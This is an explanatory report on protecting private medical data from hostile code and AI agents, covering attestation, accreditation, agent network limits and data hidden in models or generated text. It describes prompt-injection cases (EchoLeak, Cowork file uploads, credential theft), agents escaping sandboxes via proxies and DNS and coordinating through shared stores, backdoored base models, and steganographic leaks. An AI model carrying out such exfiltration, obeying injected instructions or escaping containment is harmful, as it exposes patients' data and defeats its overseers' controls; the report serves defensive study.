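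Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models on its own AI chips for features on users' phones. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the system that year. It found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' network addresses, which could reveal a user's identity under some conditions. Google considered the leak a low risk because the relay mixes traffic from many users. NCC Group also found flaws in the attestation code that could let an attacker disrupt the service. The review came before the 2026 attacks on AMD and Intel hardware.

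Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp in the same general way. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden had found a problem affecting it in step 6, where the user's device connects to the machine it has just checked. An attacker can silently divert the connection to a compromised machine, because the protocol verifies the software but not the location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine server's report.

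Sakurai thinks the danger is narrower. If the report includes the server's own certificate, a relay attack works only when a private key has leaked, and a diversion does harm only when it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. Sakurai concludes that proof of who manages the machine solves both problems, but assumes that the attested software has no bugs that could leak a key and leaves preventing such bugs to others.

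In all three services, the company that runs the servers also chooses the software. The public log and outside reviews are the main protection against a leak deliberately built into the software. These measures would not confine a program like the biotechnology company's, which its author wants to keep secret.

### Accreditation of secure research environments

A hardware signature also can't cover the building, the staff, or the rules about who receives results. UK public bodies that share data for research rely on accreditation for these. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority accredits the organisations that prepare or host the data, the researchers who use it, and each research project. Accredited hosts include the Secure Research Service of the Office for National Statistics and the SAIL Databank at Swansea University. As passed, the Act left out health and adult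 social care bodies, so an NHS clinic would need a different legal route. The certification method is still a useful example.

Assessors examine a host's security, including access to the premises, control of the network, staff training and incident handling. They also assess its capability, meaning whether staff have the skills to remove identifying details and manage the data properly, including release review, the check on results before they leave. The Authority publishes a list of accredited hosts and can withdraw accreditation. Anyone who unlawfully discloses personal information received under the Act can face up to two years in prison.

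Accreditation therefore covers the gap that Intel and AMD leave. An inspector can ask who may enter the server room, whether anyone works there alone, and how the host checks new hardware. The law also gives staff a reason to refuse to help with a leak. But an inspection describes the host at one time and relies partly on documents and interviews. It can't show which program is running today, whereas attestation can do so for every connection.

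Named institutions may also matter to patients. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 966 people about scenarios that included medical research. Good explanations of trusted execution environments improved understanding but had little effect on willingness to use the technology.

A host could combine the two kinds of evidence. Any organisation can issue certificates under Sakurai's design, so an accredited research environment could sign the identifiers of the processors in its inspected rooms. The clinic would then send records only to a machine that runs the expected sandbox and belongs to that environment. A dishonest host would have to deceive its inspectors or corrupt its staff as well as defeat the hardware. The biotechnology company's program would still need a sandbox, because neither the inspectors nor the processor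 checks what the program does with a genome.

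## Network limits for AI agents that handle private data

Suppose the clinic wants an AI agent as well as an analysis program. It gives the agent access to its patient records and asks it to arrange referrals. For each patient, the agent reads the file, looks up current guidelines, finds a specialist with a free appointment, books the appointment and emails the patient.

An AI agent consists of a language model and software that calls it in a loop. The software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a web search or an email program. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

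Ryoan cuts a worker off once it has read private data, but this agent has to contact the booking service after reading the file. Every tool call can carry information to somebody outside the clinic, including searches that depend on the patient's illness and emails that describe it. Many agents also keep notes between jobs, so details from one patient's file can turn up in work for another.

### Prompt injection

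An agent also exposes the clinic to attack by people who have no connection with the code provider or the host. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it may follow an instruction that appears anywhere in that stream. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the worker acts for the attacker for the rest of that job, even though the code provider may be honest.

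EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant that can read a company's internal data. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that an outsider could extract data from Copilot by sending a single email. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* describes the general pattern, in which hidden instructions make the assistant find private data and write it into the address of a link. Any request for that address delivers the data to the attacker's server. Many such attacks wait for the user to click the link, but EchoLeak required no user action. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that Microsoft had fixed it and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

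Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from strangers, and a way to send data out, all of which the referral agent needs.

Developers train models to resist injected instructions, with partial success. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that a single attack on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a standard test. An attacker who could adapt and try 100 times succeeded 5% to 6% of the time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks defeated one combination of defences every time and got past 12 others with similar ease. An attacker who can email the clinic once can usually email it again, so the clinic also needs limits that hold when the model fails.

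### No network at all

The strictest limit is to run the agent without a network connection, so that it can't send an email or request a web page no matter who wrote the instructions it is following. The sandbox for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, denies network access by default. Anthropic stresses that blocking the network works only if file access is also limited, because an agent that can change system files could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

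The clinic could let the agent download guidelines first, then disconnect it before it opens a patient's file. The agent could still draft the referral, but staff would have to book the appointment and send the email.

The draft itself can carry data out, even hidden in ordinary wording. So can the agent's memory, if an offline job leaves notes that a later job reads with the network on. Anthropic also warns that an injected instruction saved in memory reloads each time the agent starts. Deleting the agent's files after every job prevents both uses of memory, and Anthropic does this for code that Claude runs inside its chat service. But a referral agent would then lose its record of which specialists had turned patients away.

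Someone also has to check that the network is off. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 security test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

### Allowlists and proxies

Most agents need some network access, so operators give them a list of permitted destinations, called an allowlist. All of an agent's traffic must pass through a proxy, a program that blocks any destination not on the list. This stops the agent from sending a patient's file directly to an attacker's server.

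An allowlist of network destinations doesn't stop an agent from using a permitted service on an attacker's behalf. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine and has access to a folder that the user selects. Its allowlist included Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to work. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the folder could contain hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy that enforced the allowlist let the files through because their destination was on the list.

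Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function that the service offers. The company added a second proxy, which passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries the key issued for that session. Anthropic could do this because it runs the service and can tell its own keys from an attacker's. The clinic would need a similar check for the booking site, the email service and every other destination. For a search engine, which accepts any text, there may be nothing reliable to check.

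*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes a failure at OpenAI, where sandboxed agents in training and testing systems had one permitted way out, a proxy that fetched software packages. The agents broke through the proxy to the open internet and also used it as a message board to divide up work between sandboxes.

A permitted server can also pass data on without its owner's knowledge. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used tool for running code in isolation. The security company AIR found that an agent could exploit the way servers handle digital certificates to make an approved server contact an attacker's server and deliver data to it. The sandbox never connects to the attacker's server, so its filter has nothing to block. AIR found no evidence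 that anyone had used the flaw. At the time of the report, Vercel had no patch and, according to AIR, did not yet know how to make one.

### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a server by name, it looks up the server's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The query normally ends up at a name server that the domain's owner controls, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive stolen data as part of the name being looked up. A 128-bit key fits in 26 letters and digits, so a program can send it in one lookup without making a connection afterward. An allowlist that covers only connections therefore doesn't prevent this kind of theft.

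Green reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September 2026 after an agent used DNS to reach a chatbot on the internet.

The remedy is to deny the agent direct access to DNS. Instead, the proxy checks each name against the allowlist and looks up only the permitted ones. Some allowlists permit every name under a domain, such as the booking company's. The agent can then still put data in made-up names under that domain, although only the booking company and those who handle its DNS traffic would see them. Listing each full name prevents this, but somebody has to update the list whenever the company adds a server.

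### Credentials outside the sandbox

An agent usually needs a password or access key for each service. If it leaks one, the thief can use the service without going through the clinic's proxy. Willison describes how Deno Sandbox, a commercial service, avoids this by giving the agent a meaningless placeholder. When the agent sends a request to the right service, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine and gives the machine a limited key for each session. This key can expire without affecting the user's credentials.

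In an internal test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. The prompt also told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's model-level defences check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had entered the instructions. Blocking the network connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped the theft.

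The same method can't protect patient records, since the agent has to read them. It also doesn't stop the agent from misusing a service once the proxy has logged it in. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call, but not whose reservations it could change. The clinic's agent should have a key that works only for the patient whose referral it is arranging. Even with that key, the agent could write part of the patient's file in the "notes" box of a booking form, and the proxy would still log it in.

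### Limits on volume

A limit on how much data an agent can send has the same weakness as the official limits on covert channels. It protects a whole genome but not a key or a diagnosis, which is small enough to fit within the limit. An agent allowed to send one megabyte a day could send 62,500 keys of 128 bits each.

Limiting what a request may contain lowers the rate further. Suppose the agent may only fetch pages from a fixed list of 1,000 and may add no text of its own. It still chooses which page to fetch, so it can leak a 128-bit key in 13 requests to anyone who can read the site's visitor log, as with the classifier that had 1,000 labels.

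Unusual traffic can also alert staff, but this helps only if they respond. Green writes that one OpenAI team saw an agent post on the message board in late May but did nothing. The security team acted in early July, after the agents sent so much traffic that the package service crashed. An agent that sent a few hundred bits a day would never trigger that kind of alarm.

### Human approval

Many agents ask a person for approval before doing something with lasting effects, such as sending an email. A person can catch problems that a filter is likely to miss, such as a referral letter addressed to a stranger. But Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of the requests they saw. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic attributes the high rate to people paying less attention to each request as the number grows.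 It also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often.

Anthropic responded by reducing the number of permission requests. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent work on the user's project without asking, which cut requests by 84%. Auto mode goes further by letting another model decide which commands to allow. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" ones, which go beyond what the user wanted. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison recounts that in some runs, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

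How well approval prevents leaks also depends on what the approver knows. Programmers can often judge a command before Claude Code runs it, but Anthropic did not expect this of office workers, so it gave Cowork a virtual machine with fixed limits. A receptionist at the clinic could judge an email to a patient, but might not notice a leak in a booking that looks reasonable. If a specialist has eight free appointments, an agent can leak three bits of data through its choice of appointment.

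### Whether a sandbox is enough

Green is concerned about agents that run in separate sandboxes but can still read what other agents write. At OpenAI, such agents left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. With agents, injected text hijacks one agent, which then passes the text to another. The text could also spread through email, Slack or shared documents. Green notes that OpenAI has released evidence that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, although nobody has yet seen one spread outside tests.

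Even perfect sandboxing of each agent may not stop infected messages from spreading. A clinic's agent, for example, must read and send email, so an infected message from a specialist's agent could arrive and be passed on through permitted services. A better sandbox would still limit what the hijacked agent could reach in the meantime.

Others put more of the blame on poor sandboxes. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that a freely available model from 2025 could have broken out and attacked other networks in the same way. Ptacek thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Green's own account supports part of this view, because OpenAI rebuilt the affected machine after the crash without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

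The evidence on well-tested sandboxes is mixed. Anthropic says that the standard isolation software in its products held up and that its own additions failed. But Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which concluded from a later test that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Isolation also makes monitoring harder. Anthropic's business customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so they had to rely on logs retrieved afterwards.

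### Tracking what an agent has read

An allowlist applies the same rule before and after the agent opens a stranger's email. Two systems from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, instead make the agent's permissions depend on where its information came from.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. As in Ryoan, the model's output inherits the labels of everything the model has read. A single untrusted source makes the output untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the output. For example, if the doctor, the nurse and the patient may read a test result, and the doctor, the nurse and the receptionist may read a note, only the doctor and the nurse may read a summary of both.

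Ordinary software, which no injected text can talk round, checks the labels before each tool call. It applies two rules:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a step with lasting effects only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who already have the right to read it.

A tool that sends data out must satisfy at least one of these rules, and other tools with lasting effects must satisfy the first rule.

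On their own, these rules would stop the referral agent from booking anything after it had read one email from outside, because every later decision would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name such as "email 1" and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the stored text to a tool without reading it. It can also use a second, "quarantined" model to extract a fact from the text, such as a proposed date. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools, so an instruction injected into the email cannot make it call one.

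CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the two jobs more strictly. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), one model writes a complete program from the user's request alone, before it sees any untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data as the program runs, and CaMeL checks where each detail of a tool call came from. Because the program is fixed in advance, CaMeL cannot carry out a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list". FIDES lets its main model open the list, but the restrictions on untrusted data then apply to the model's later actions.

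### What the tracking stops and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated workplaces. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without a defence, 152 injections succeeded. A simpler defence, which removes tools that the task does not need, reduced the number to 20. With FIDES and its label checks, none succeeded.

The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. "Label checks only" means an ordinary agent that must obey the rules but has no way to set untrusted text aside.

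| Type of task | No defence | Label checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Many of the lost banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES is designed to block this because it can't tell a genuine bill from an injected one, so a better model won't recover those tasks. A better model can recover tasks that failed because GPT-4o mixed up the names of stored texts or opened them needlessly. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss on AgentDojo at up to 30% for systems of this type, including CaMeL. FIDES lost more than that on banking and messaging with GPT-4o.

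They also argue that such comparisons are unfair, because an agent without these checks would in practice need a person to approve its risky steps. Using o3-mini, they counted the approvals each agent needed across all the tasks it completed. An ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 per run of the benchmark, and FIDES needed 18.8. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, tells the model the rules so that it can plan around them, and it completed 59.1%.

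Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. An emailed list of ten tasks then needs one approval instead of ten. With fewer requests, people should read each one more carefully. But a mistake becomes more serious, because approving a poisoned email marks every instruction in it as trusted. The tests assume that the user would reject any harmful request, which Anthropic's experience with approval fatigue gives reason to doubt.

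The labels also miss some leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) gives an example in which CaMeL fails to label information because the program does not take a certain branch. The short program that revealed a patient's carrier status by leaving a public variable at 0 leaked in the same way. FIDES is designed not to track secrets that leak through a program's choice of branch.

Both systems are designed for a trustworthy model that reads hostile text. If the biotechnology company had trained the agent's model to steal data, the model could read a patient's file, which the clinic's own system labels as trusted, and email it to the company without an injected instruction. FIDES would allow this under the first rule, because no untrusted data had influenced the decision. The clinic could prevent it by requiring every outgoing message to satisfy the second rule, so that only people with the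 right to read the file could receive its contents. The agent would then need approval to send anything from the file to a new specialist. A hostile model could still leak information through its choice of permitted services and the order and timing of its requests to them.

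## Data hidden in a trained model

An agent leaks data through the messages it sends while it works, but a program that trains a model on private data can hide the data in the model without sending any messages.

Suppose the clinic wants a model that predicts disease from a patient's record. The biotechnology company supplies a training program, which reads thousands of records and produces a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The clinic then shares the model with other hospitals or lets outsiders send it queries. Ryoan could run the training program and block its other channels, but would still have to deliver the model. Padding the output to a fixed length wouldn't help, because the model already has the same number of weights whatever the records contain.

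### Hostile training code in an isolated environment

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov introduced this attack in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017). They assumed isolation works perfectly. The attacker writes the training code but can't watch it run or communicate with it, and the environment erases everything except the model afterwards. The data owner tests the model on records held back from training and accepts it if it is accurate enough. Later, the attacker either obtains the weights, for instance because the owner publishes them, or can only query the model and read its answers.

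Some businesses already worked in much this way. Algorithmia, an online marketplace, let customers run other people's programs on their own data. The programs could have secret source code, and Algorithmia advised customers with sensitive data to choose ones without internet access.

Earlier research dealt with models that leak data by accident. A model may respond differently to records from its training data than to new ones, which can reveal that a particular patient was in the dataset. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues note in *Survey* (2021) that this can happen even with models that perform well on new data. Song and colleagues liken such leaks to side channels and their own attack to a covert channel.

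### Four ways to store data in a model

**Low-order bits.** The last bits of a weight, like the last digits of a long decimal, have little effect on the model's predictions. The program trains the model normally, then overwrites these bits with compressed training data. Anyone who has the weights and knows the scheme can read the data back without errors.

**Weight values.** Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Programmers often add a term to the loss for legitimate reasons, such as keeping the weights small. A hostile program adds one that makes the weights correlate with a list of secret values, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The attacker rescales the weights to get an approximate copy of the picture.

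**Signs.** A similar term pushes each weight to be positive for a 1 and negative for a 0.

**Answers to chosen queries.** This method works even if the attacker never sees the weights. The program adds made-up inputs to the training data and gives each one a label that encodes part of the secret. If the model sorts faces into two classes, for example, one class can stand for 0 and the other for 1. The model learns these arbitrary labels alongside its real task. The attacker then generates the same inputs again, submits them to the model, and reads the secret from its answers.

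### How much a model can hold

If a model has *n* weights and the attacker can use *b* bits of each, the weights can carry at most *n* × *b* bits. For a language model with 7 billion weights and 2 usable bits in each, that is

7 billion × 2 = 14 billion bits = 1.75 gigabytes.

About 1.75 gigabytes of data can be hidden in a model with 7 billion weights, enough for two uncompressed human genomes or 109 million 128-bit encryption keys. At 16 bits per weight, the model's file is 14 gigabytes, and hiding the data doesn't make it larger. The sign method hides one bit per weight, so it can hide at most 875 megabytes in the same model.

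Two bits per weight is a cautious figure, since Song and colleagues could overwrite 18 to 22 bits of each 32-bit weight before accuracy dropped significantly. An attacker who can only send queries is much more restricted. As with the classifier that leaked a key, each answer carries at most log₂(n) bits, where n is the number of possible labels.

### What the 2017 experiments recovered

The researchers tested their methods on public collections of small photographs, faces, newsgroup posts and film reviews. The table shows one result for each method. The face results come from a model that classified people by gender. Pixel errors are averages on a scale from 0 to 255.

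| Method | Training data recovered | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | About 70% of a corpus of 10,000 newsgroup documents | +0.02 or −0.11, depending on the type of model |
| Weight values | 200 face images, with a pixel error of 15 | −0.16 |
| Signs | 25 face images, with a pixel error of 0.15 | +0.01 |
| Answers to queries | 17 face images, with a pixel error of 11.4 | −0.50 |

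Recovering the 17 faces took 170,000 queries. Each image had 50 × 50 pixels, and the researchers reduced each pixel to one of 16 shades, which takes four bits. Each answer from the model revealed one bit, so each face needed 10,000 queries.

Accuracy fell more on harder tasks. When the model had to identify which of 530 people a face belonged to, the sign method lowered accuracy by up to 2.6 percentage points and the query method by up to 3.7. But the clinic would notice a loss of this size only if it had an honestly trained model for comparison.

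### Later attacks on image models

A small amount of random noise in the weights destroys data hidden in the low-order bits. *Transpose Attack* (Amit, Levy and Mirsky, 2023) describes a method meant to withstand such noise better. The attacker's program trains one set of weights for two tasks. The model classifies images when run forwards, but when its layers are run in reverse order, it takes an index number and produces the training image stored under that number. The paper reports that some models could memorise tens of thousands of images. The attacker needs the weights to run the model backwards, but the data owner sees an ordinary classifier with the expected design.

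*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to recover whole images from a model by querying it. The attacker submits a pattern that encodes an image number and a position, and the model's output contains the patch of the image at that position. Storing 5,000 images reduced accuracy by about 9% on two standard benchmarks, which an owner might well notice. A model that marked regions in brain scans could memorise its entire training set with a 4.2% loss in performance.

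Medical scans are harder to steal because they are large. Li, Ayache and Delingette studied the problem in *Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (2022), which considered hospital "data lakes" where outside researchers can train models on patient data but can take away only the model. Their later paper, *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (2025), uses a neural network to compress each scan before hiding it in the model. This reduced CT scans to about one sixty-seventh of their size under ordinary lossless compression. At least 100 scans fitted into an exported model of about 300 megabytes, and the recovered scans were good enough to train another model for the same task. The exported model's size would be a poor warning sign, since some widely used image models exceed 500 megabytes.

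### Altered base models

In all these attacks, the attacker interferes with the training itself. With language models, the attacker may not need to. An organisation that wants its own language model usually downloads a "base" model that someone else has trained and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the organisation's data.

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that the publisher of a base model can prepare it to reveal the data that others later use to fine-tune it. Before release, the publisher trains the model to respond to a special instruction by repeating a user query from its training data. This behaviour survives fine-tuning, after which the model repeats queries from the new owner's data. The publisher only needs to query the fine-tuned model, and doesn't need access to the owner's dataset or training code.

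The researchers tested four models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on two sets of 5,000 examples, one general and one that included financial questions. The attacker asks for queries that begin with a particular word, so it helps to know the private queries' opening words. The researchers recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word by guessing these words from public datasets. They recovered 94.9% when they knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, but this took 200 attempts for each query in the set.

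The altered models did as well as unaltered ones on two general tests, so ordinary testing would not expose them. The clinic could prompt a model to repeat its training data and check whether it does so unusually well. This revealed altered models when the publisher's secret instruction was in plain English, but not when it was a string of nonsense.

The attack recovers queries but not their responses, and some of the output is invented. It works only if the owner fine-tunes the model to predict the queries as well as the responses, which was the default in TRL, a popular training library that the researchers used. For a clinic, the queries may be more sensitive than the responses, because a question to a medical assistant often includes the patient's history.

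### Hostile model code

Passwords and access keys are harder to extract than sentences because they are random and rare in the training data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack using an altered base model recovered no such secrets, but one using a backdoor in the code downloaded with the model succeeded.

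To run a model, a computer needs code that describes how the layers fit together. Standard libraries include this code for common designs, but some publishers supply their own, which the user has to allow to run. The researchers found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, required this permission. They also cite a study that found more than 45,000 repositories, across five platforms, containing code that runs automatically. None of the platforms sandboxed this code.

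In this attack, the owner writes the training script and trains offline. The hostile model code searches for text formatted like a secret, such as an access key, and trains the model to return each one in response to a numbered request. The response includes a check code, which lets the attacker tell a real secret from an invented one.

To measure the attack's success, the researchers planted artificial secrets in datasets for programming, medical questions and email summaries. The secrets made up about 0.37% of the text, which matched the natural rate in the emails. The attack recovered between 98.4% and 100% of them exactly from a Llama model with three billion weights, and the model's performance on the real task fell by 1% to 3%. The attack became less reliable when the model had more to memorise. With secrets at 0.68% of the text, the success rate was 67% for this model and 85% for one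 with eight billion weights.

The owner would have little warning. Training took 13.8% longer, but the code left its extra term out of the reported loss, so the loss looked much like a normal run's. Four automatic code scanners raised no alerts. Two AI models reviewed the code 30 times in total, and neither recognised the attack. The researchers acknowledge that a person might find it by tracing the flow of data through the code by hand.

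### Updates in federated learning

In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a coordinator, which averages them and returns an improved model for the next round.

An update can contain raw data even if nobody tried to hide any in it. Suppose the model's first layer multiplies a patient's values x₁, x₂, … by weights and adds a constant. After training on that one patient, the standard method changes each weight by an amount proportional to *d* × xⱼ and the constant by an amount proportional to *d*, where *d* depends on the model's error. Unless *d* is zero, anyone who sees these changes can divide each weight's change by the constant's change to get the patient's values. Training on many patients at once mixes their values together, but researchers have developed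 ways to reconstruct images from such updates too.

A hostile program doesn't need this, because it can write records directly into the low-order bits of the update. Using 2 bits in each of 7 billion weights, it can send 1.75 gigabytes every round. Amit and colleagues point out that the coordinator often distributes the initial training code as well as collecting the results. A dishonest coordinator would then both provide the code and receive the hidden records, and each hospital would have to clean every update before sending it.

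### Which countermeasures work

The table shows whether each of five countermeasures stops each kind of leak. "Unclear" means that the studies discussed here did not test the countermeasure against that leak and that the result can't be inferred from how the attack works.

| Where the data is hidden | Rounding the weights | Further training by the owner | Trusted training code | Refusing supplied model code | Allowing queries only |
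|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | Yes, if it removes enough bits | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weight values or signs | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Image model run backwards | Unclear | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answers to chosen queries | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Altered base model | No | No | Only with the right setting | No | No |
| Hostile model code | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | No |

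Song and colleagues suggest replacing the low-order bits of each weight with random noise to destroy any data hidden there. This shouldn't harm the model, because the attack uses only bits that have little effect on it. Rounding those bits away works the same way, but the owner has to remove as many bits as the attacker might have used. If the attacker filled 22 bits of each weight and the owner removed 16, six bits of hidden data would remain in each weight.

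Rounding a model's weights can fail to remove data hidden in them. It leaves the signs of all but the smallest weights unchanged, and the small changes it makes to the values barely affect a picture stored in them. Rounding also failed against altered base models. After Zhang and colleagues rounded a fine-tuned model's weights to eight bits, its answers matched the private queries as closely as before.

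An attacker who expects noise can also choose a file format that withstands it. Li and colleagues found that noise made their most compact files of medical scans unreadable, but files in a sturdier format survived. For CT scans, the sturdier format took up about 40 times as much space, so a 626-megabyte model could hold only four scans. Enough noise to destroy those four would also have seriously damaged the model.

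**Further training.** The same researchers propose that the data owner do the last stage of training. The owner first checks that the loss matches the model's stated purpose, then trains until every weight has changed.

Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, compared eight versions of this defence on medical images. All eight destroyed data hidden in the low-order bits. Ordinary further training was much less effective against a model that stores images so that they can be recovered by running it backwards. On pictures of skin conditions, it reduced the recovered images' similarity to the originals from 95.6% to 73.2%. The researchers' own version, which changes the earliest layers most, reduced it to 11.5%. The model's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 70.5%.

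Their method didn't suit every model, and one tested on high-resolution chest X-rays failed to regain its performance afterwards. The researchers also say an attacker might adapt by fixing the early weights to the hidden data and training only the rest of the model. In preliminary tests, data hidden this way seemed to survive better.

Further training on the private data worsens the leak from an altered base model. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's answers matched the private queries more closely as the number of passes through the data rose from one to ten.

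**Trusted training code.** If the clinic trains the model with code it can trust, the company cannot use the 2017 methods. Reading the company's code may not be enough, because the extra loss terms look like ordinary ones and the made-up training examples resemble those produced by a common technique for improving accuracy. The clinic could write its own script with standard libraries, but then the company would have to reveal its training method or do without it. Luzon and colleagues add that an attacker can also tamper with a library or the training data, so the clinic needs to trust those too.

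Trusted code stops the attack through an altered base model only if it doesn't train the model to predict the queries. When Zhang and colleagues left the queries out of the prediction task, the average match between the model's answers and the private queries fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. An unaltered model fine-tuned in the usual way scored 13.4%. This is a simple fix for a model that learns from questions and answers. It doesn't work if the clinic wants the model to learn from continuous text, such as doctors' notes, which has no separate query to leave out.

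Differential privacy during training also stopped both language-model attacks, but at a heavy cost in performance, and hostile model code could switch it off.

**Refusing supplied model code.** Li and colleagues recommend that owners block publishers' code by default. This stops the attack completely, but it also rules out many popular models unless a standard library supports their design. A sandbox is no substitute, because during training the hostile code only performs calculations, as any model must. They also advise removing passwords and keys from the data before training, which would protect the clinic's credentials but not its patients' histories.

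If the clinic keeps the weights and only answers queries, outsiders can't read low-order bits, weight values or signs, or run the model backwards. They can still attack through queries. Limiting the number of queries helps with a classifier that returns only a label. At 1,000 queries a day, an attacker would need ten days to recover one face with the 2017 method. A limit helps much less with a language model, which can return a whole record in one answer.

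The clinic could also screen queries and answers. Luzon and colleagues were able to detect their image patterns by measuring how random the pixels were, but they warn that an attacker might disguise the patterns. Li and colleagues tested a safety filter on their language model's answers. The filter let through 23% of the stolen secrets when they were in plain text and 94% when the attack encoded them. A model might also hide data in ordinary-looking replies.

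Who may send queries therefore matters more than how many they send. If only the clinic's own staff can use the model, and nobody passes its answers on, the company receives nothing through any of these methods. But then the clinic can't share the model with other hospitals.

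## Data hidden in the text a language model writes

When a clinic sends out text that a language model wrote, the text can leak the clinic's private data, even if nobody trained the model on that data and its weights never leave the clinic.

Suppose the clinic downloads a model that its publisher advertises for medical letters, and runs it on a computer with no network connection. The model reads a patient's file and drafts a letter to the patient's employer about sick leave. A doctor checks that the letter doesn't mention the diagnosis, and the clinic sends it. But the model has encoded the diagnosis in its choice of words, and anyone who knows the publisher's code can decode it. This is steganography, the hiding of a message inside content that looks ordinary.

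In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) built models that hide parts of their prompts in their replies. In their scenario, an attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to do this, then shares it on a site such as Hugging Face as an improved tool for summaries or email. The attacker doesn't need prompt injection or access to the victim's computer. They only need to read what the victim publishes, or send an innocent email and wait for a reply that the model wrote. The altered model has a standard design and runs on standard software, so refusing publishers' own code doesn't protect the clinic from this attack.

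### One bit per word

Each token, a word or piece of a word, has a number in the model's vocabulary. In TrojanStego, an even-numbered token stands for 0 and an odd-numbered one for 1.

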